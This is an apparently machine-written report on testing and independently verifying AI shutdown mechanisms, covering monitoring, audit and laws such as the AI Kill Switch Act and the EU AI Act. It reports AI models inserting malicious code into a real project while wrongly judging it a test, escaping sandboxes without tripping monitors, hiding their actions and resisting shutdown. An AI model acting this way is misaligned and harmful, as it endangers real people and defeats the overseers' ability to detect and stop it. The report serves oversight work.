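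Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI evaluation in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Bad behaviour therefore counts against a model even if it recognises the test, although good behaviour under those conditions is only weak evidence in its favour.

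The best reply to this objection is to build links that work whatever the model does. After the July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". An operator can achieve this more fully for some of the seven links than for others.

Halting can be almost independent of the model if the agent cannot access the control. The halting test replaces the model with a script, which cannot recognise a test. The safe state, in which clerks pay bills by hand and ordinary software controls restarts, is also largely independent of the model, and so is confirmation if the verifier uses records that the agent cannot alter.

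The decision link depends on people, but a model could still influence it if the engineers ask the agent to explain an alarm and believe the answer. They should judge the alarm from outside records instead.

Delivery and end of effects depend on the model less obviously, because the agent's earlier actions determine how many copies, logins and scheduled jobs there are to find. The model does not affect other parts of these steps, such as whether a bank refuses a revoked login. An agent that starts no hidden copies in a drill might still start them in real use, so a clean drill would provide little evidence about the chance of finding them.

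Detection depends most on the model, because a monitor can only raise an alarm if the model does something it can detect. AISI's researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网科技, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's announcement, found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening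 faster than the researchers had expected.

A planted payment cannot show how often a model would hide what it was doing, so the company should also limit the damage an undetected agent can do. A daily spending limit at the bank, for example, applies whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

### Combining results by formal rules

When the company changes its software, customers or model, someone has to work out which test results still apply and what they jointly support. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes automating this with the Composable Assurance Framework. The framework stores each test result as a machine-readable record containing the property's name and description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the result holds. Formal rules then determine how the results combine.

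Zhao illustrates the rules with a chatbot that looks up facts in a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and the developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. One rule updates the collection's accuracy to the weighted average, 92%. Another accepts the chatbot's search score only if its training finished properly. After release, a monitor finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. This is above the 4% limit for an automatic rollback, so the software restores the previous version.

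When one component changes, the framework's software finds every result that depends on it and rechecks only those, which would be useful for a shutdown mechanism. If the invoice company replaced its login server, for example, the records for delivery and end of effects would lapse immediately, even if no one remembered that they depended on that server.

The rules for combining numbers need more care. For two models that vote on an answer, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests taking the lower score and calls this conservative. But suppose the scores mean that the models answer correctly on 80% and 60% of inputs, and the system needs both to be right. Then 60% is the best case, and both might be right on as few as 40% of inputs. If each of the seven links in the shutdown chain works 99% of the time, the same rule gives 99% for the whole chain, when the true figure could be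 93%.

The weighted average correctly describes the collection as a whole, but users who ask mainly about the new documents will get answers that are only 80% accurate. In a shutdown, a high average across copies would likewise hide the one copy that never received the order.

The framework also has no rule for failures that share a cause. The company could add one by listing in each record the logins, networks and people that the result depends on. The software could then block any calculation that multiplies the failure rates of two stop routes with an entry in common. Zhao presents the chatbot as a single illustration and accepts that the framework works best with evidence that is certain and easy to measure. For other evidence, Zhao suggests signed expert reviews and ranges instead of single values. At present, the framework is more convincing for keeping evidence up to date than for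 calculating whether a system is safe.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that even with perfect rules for combining results, tests cannot support claims of very high reliability. A commercial aircraft must not have a catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Bloomfield and Rushby call a failure rate of one in 1,000 "weak" assurance. The 299 clean trials discussed above do not reach even that level, which would take 2,995 clean trials at the same confidence.

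Regulators still certify aircraft, because engineers also examine how they work. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how the two kinds of evidence combine. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. But if engineers have also studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then after the same *n* hours it will probably run for another 10*n* hours without failing.

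This lets an operator test long enough to justify a first year with few copies in use, then rely on that year's experience to justify using more copies in the second. Koopman, a critic whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite, objects to this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there was good reason for confidence at the start. The approach also requires the future to resemble the past, so an update to the system can cancel the benefit of that experience.

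AI models fit this method badly because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to be 95% confident that they contain no faults, and developers replace them often. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely on checks outside the AI, preferably by checkers that differ from the system they check. A stop control can meet the method's conditions because it can be a small piece of conventional software, separate from the model. Engineers can examine it line by line and leave it unchanged when a new model arrives.

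The invoice company could then make a stronger claim about halting than its trials alone would support, but its claim about detection would be much weaker. The company would have to justify the 95% as carefully as any test result, because the tenfold gain depends on it.

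## Who can verify the steps independently, and what does the law require?

So far, the invoice company has designed its own tests, run them and judged the results, and its customers have to trust its account. Someone else could check the work, but the value of that check depends on whom the checker answers to and where the evidence comes from.

### Four degrees of independence

The nearest checker is another team in the same department. If one group of engineers built the stop control, the group that manages logins could run the drill. That group knows the systems and can start tomorrow, but it may share the builders' assumptions, and both groups report to a manager who wants the agent running again.

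Another department, such as internal audit, can report a failure to the board without going through the head of engineering. But its staff still depend on the company for their salaries and may know too little about cloud software to recognise a badly designed test.

An outside auditor may have seen stop controls fail at other companies. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, and decides which records to hand over. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an independent checker takes no money from the organisation and does not answer to it, even when working inside its building. Few commercial auditors would meet that standard. A company could come closer to it by letting its customers choose and pay the auditor.

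A government can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines, and it does not depend on the company for business. But it may lack engineers who understand the system, and it has its own interests. In June, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models based on disputed evidence. An agency that issues such an order is not a neutral judge of whether it was justified.

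In September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted part of this range by signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Perez, the accord recommends internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. It does not mention halting an AI system.

Independent people also need independent evidence. Under Lu's principle, neither the agents nor the control being tested may alter that evidence. A government inspector who reads a log that the agent could have edited has weaker evidence than a junior colleague who reads the bank's own records. The invoice company should apply the same principle to the engineers who built the stop control, so that they cannot change the pass criterion after a bad drill. Lu also recommends recording the configuration used in each test. A verifier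 can then see whether the company tested the system it is running today.

### What a verifier needs to see

For most links, a verifier needs some combination of the inventory, timed drill records, logs that the system cannot alter, and a live demonstration. The company can publish the results without publishing most of this material.

| Link | What the verifier needs | What the company can publish |
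|---|---|---|
| Detection | Times of the planted payment orders, the paging service's record of each alarm, and a count of false alarms | The share of planted orders caught, the slowest alarm and the false alarm rate |
| Decision | The duty rota, the engineers' written authority to stop the agent, and a drill that the verifier starts without warning | The job titles of those who can order a stop, the number of drills and the slowest response |
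| Delivery | The inventory, and the cloud providers' own lists of running processes | The number of copies reached out of the total, and the time for the slowest |
| Halting | A live demonstration using a script that refuses to stop, and the host computers' records | The number of runs in which every process ended in time |
| End of effects | The bank's records of the marked payments, and the result of trying every login | The number of marked payments and logins that still went through |
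| Safe state | The company's payment records beside the bank's, restart records, and a demonstration of paying by hand | The number of mismatches and unplanned restarts |
| Confirmation | The outside log itself, and verdicts from runs where the right answer is known | The share of verdicts that were correct |

The verifier should choose when a live demonstration happens, which customer's account it covers and what the agent is doing at the time. Otherwise the company can rehearse one stop until it works and show only that one.

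A verifier can check a random sample of records instead of reading them all. Suppose the company keeps 100 drill records and has falsified five of them. If the verifier picks 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is about 68%. Picking 40 raises it to about 93%. Sampling works only if the company cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier wants.

The company can prevent that with a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. After each drill, the company adds some random text to the record, so that nobody can guess the contents from the string, then runs the hash function and publishes the result. Months later, the verifier repeats the calculation on the record and compares the strings. A match shows nobody has altered the record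 since the company published the string, although the record may have been false from the start.

Some material, such as working logins or a map of the network, is too sensitive to copy. A verifier can inspect it on the company's premises and take away only the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

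### The AI Kill Switch Act, link by link

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make the Department of Homeland Security responsible for this kind of checking. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The invoice company is too small, but the bill might cover the provider of its model.

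| Link | What the introduced text would require | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A report to the department within 15 days of learning about a "covered incident" | Any duty to monitor for incidents |
| Decision | The department may order proportionate action once it determines that a covered incident has occurred | Who inside the company can order a stop, and how quickly |
| Delivery | Notice to users and operators where practicable | An inventory of running copies |
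| Halting | The ability to stop inference (running the model to produce outputs), end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down | A time limit, and a definition of "shut down" |
| End of effects | Nothing specific | Queued work, sub-agents and credentials |
| Safe state | Preservation of the model and its activity records after an order | Conditions for restarting |
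| Confirmation | The company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the department verifies this | Verification before an emergency |

The department would also have to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but it would not have to require anything on either point.

The bill is strongest on confirmation, because it would require the department to check what the company says "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". These methods differ in strength. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a system sends about itself, so if the department relied on it alone, the company or even the AI might be able to alter the evidence.

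The department's duty to verify begins only after it issues an order and the company confirms compliance. The text as introduced does not require routine drills, so the first outside test of a company's stop control could come during a real emergency. Supervisors at Buncefield might have learned in the same way that nobody had connected their red button.

Two other provisions might partly fill this gap. The department would issue its rules on stop capabilities every year, and it might argue that to "maintain" a capability includes testing it. It could also open investigations and subpoena documents, including any drill records, without waiting for an emergency. Separately, it would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and these could include tests like those in the table of evidence.

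Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. But a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery. This exception is sensible for faults found in drills, because a company that fears a fine for every fault has a reason not to look for them. Read literally, though, the exception could also excuse a company whose stop control failed in an emergency, if the company repaired the defect in time.

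A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Without some exemption, a drill in which an agent resists shutdown could count as an incident, because the definition includes interference with a shutdown instruction. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

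The exemption arguably ended once the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it probably would not cover a model that the company offers to nobody. California's existing incident law, SB 53, has a narrower exemption. According to Perez, it requires reports of certain deceptive behaviour by a model unless the behaviour occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so that exemption would be less likely to cover the agents' efforts to hide what they were doing.

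### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Other bills cover different parts of the shutdown chain. In late June, Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal has proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he says would require independent audits.

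The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could limit the outside checks that states require. As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, it would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing, incident reporting and risk transparency obligations on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would leave more protective state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the revised text had not appeared.

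### The European "stop" button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must enable a human overseer to interrupt these systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. This requirement covers parts of the decision link, the halting link and the safe state link. The Act does not define a safe state, and Perez finds that no public authority has the power to use the button.

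The provider must describe its oversight measures in the system's technical documentation. If that documentation is missing, national authorities can restrict or recall the system. Complete documentation would satisfy that check without showing that the shutdown button works.

The legal duty can also move to a company that is less able to carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider under the Act, even though the original developer may still be running the model on its own servers. A verifier therefore has to find out who can stop each part of the system, as well as who is legally responsible.

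None of this applies yet. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### California and Illinois

California has come closest to asking for repeated outside tests of a shutdown mechanism. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a state agency, in *Executive Order N-9-26*, to assess several changes to the law. One was a kill switch for frontier (the most advanced) models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Another would place such verifiers inside developers' laboratories. Such verification would address the lack of routine checks in the federal bill, but the order required only recommendations.

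As Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Newsom had already vetoed a bill with a kill switch requirement two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, went further than the federal proposal by specifying that a full shutdown had to include the training run, the model and every version derived from it that the developer controlled. It also required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down.

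The agency's recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. The state legislature would need to pass these proposals for them to become law.

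A law that Newsom signed in September lets California certify independent verification organisations, but the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed independent audits, due to begin in 2030, from an earlier AI safety bill in response to its opponents.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit could check whether a developer runs drills and repairs the faults they reveal, but it would be a poor substitute for the drills themselves. The invoice company's delivery result expires after 90 days, or as soon as the model changes, so an auditor who visits once a year would usually see a result that has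 expired or is about to.

### Forty sets of rules

The same gaps appear elsewhere. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI-generated content, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again.

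Only three of the seven address an AI system while it is running: the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's. The rest mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. The California law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

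Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national law in allocating responsibility. After a serious incident, developers and providers must notify the authorities and take technical measures to correct, suspend or recall the system. The authorities can also demand a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Many officials can therefore require a shutdown, but no single body is responsible for preparing for one.

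No law in the survey provides for stopping a system in several places at once, and none covers the chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program. Under the EU's AI Act, the company using a high-risk system decides for itself whether a risk is serious enough to suspend the system, so an outsider who disagrees may learn of the problem only afterwards.

The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so some AI systems face stopping duties that it does not count. Its total also depends on what counts as a stop, and would be six without the labelling law.

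Company policies do little to fill the gaps. Perez found that none of four corporate frameworks requires developers to build a way to interrupt a running model. Microsoft's comes closest to a measurable claim about delivery, because it requires developers to state how long it takes to turn off a feature everywhere. If Microsoft published those times, an outsider could compare them with the times measured in a drill.

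### The dispute over OpenAI's logs

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much the terms of access matter. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs on 10 August. OpenAI referred him to published accounts, including METR's, but did not release the logs. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute. He wrote that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and had not seen all of the models' output.

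Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI a week later. Citing the *New York Times*, he said the company had dictated the terms of the audit and provided only one week of data. The two letters give different periods, but both periods ended before 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests, so no outsider appears to have checked the shutdown itself. Casar also asked what a verifier would ask about an inventory, namely whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action its models took, and on what basis.

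Three days after Blumenthal's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work, though neither promised access.

Such access could settle many of the questions in the two letters if it includes the right records. An evaluator checking a shutdown mechanism needs the company's security logs and the list of who holds administrator rights, which many employees of a large company cannot read. The evaluator also needs permission to start an unannounced drill and to publish a failure. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when the findings become embarrassing. Even evaluators with full access cannot stop anything, so Rosenbacke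 and colleagues propose moving later to contracts, and then laws, that give an outsider that power.

### What to keep secret and what to publish

There are good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. An attack log may contain working credentials, customer data and descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses. Someone who learns which account the stop order uses can try to disable that account first, and an AI agent with internet access could find the same information if it were published. Companies may also report faults more candidly to a regulator that will not publish them.

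Existing and proposed laws give these reasons considerable weight. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. Officials who pass on such reports must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt all non-public information that companies submit under it. The department would have to report to Congress why it issued an order, who received it and what it demanded, but that report would not have to include whether the stop worked.

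The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders find things that companies and their chosen investigators miss. Blumenthal describes researchers who, after OpenAI and METR had published their accounts, discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The AI agents that wrote the posts identified themselves as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence of where the agents came from, but the posts were public, so anyone could examine them. Disclosure would also help other operators estimate how often stop controls fail and how often two fail together.

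Giving the supervisor and the public different levels of access resolves much of the conflict. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read the full record of each important decision while the public reads a summary. The company may withhold details from the summary only for a stated reason and period, and it may never conceal that the record exists. The supervisor does not release the names of employees who objected to a decision, so a junior engineer can object without risking their career. For a shutdown mechanism, the company could describe a failure publicly after repairing the fault, as software companies often do with security flaws.

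Rosenbacke and colleagues also set four requirements for a public answer about who can stop a system: a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", and say the company should admit it if nobody has done so.

The invoice company's public statement might then read: "Our head of platform operations, whose name is below, is responsible for stopping the agent. Between 1 September and 30 November, an auditor chosen by our customers started 12 unannounced drills. In 11 of them, every copy of the agent stopped within five minutes of the alarm. In the other, two copies kept running because a login had expired, and we replaced the login the next day. We have never had to stop the agent in a real emergency." Customers could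 check this statement with the auditor, and it would give a thief little useful information.
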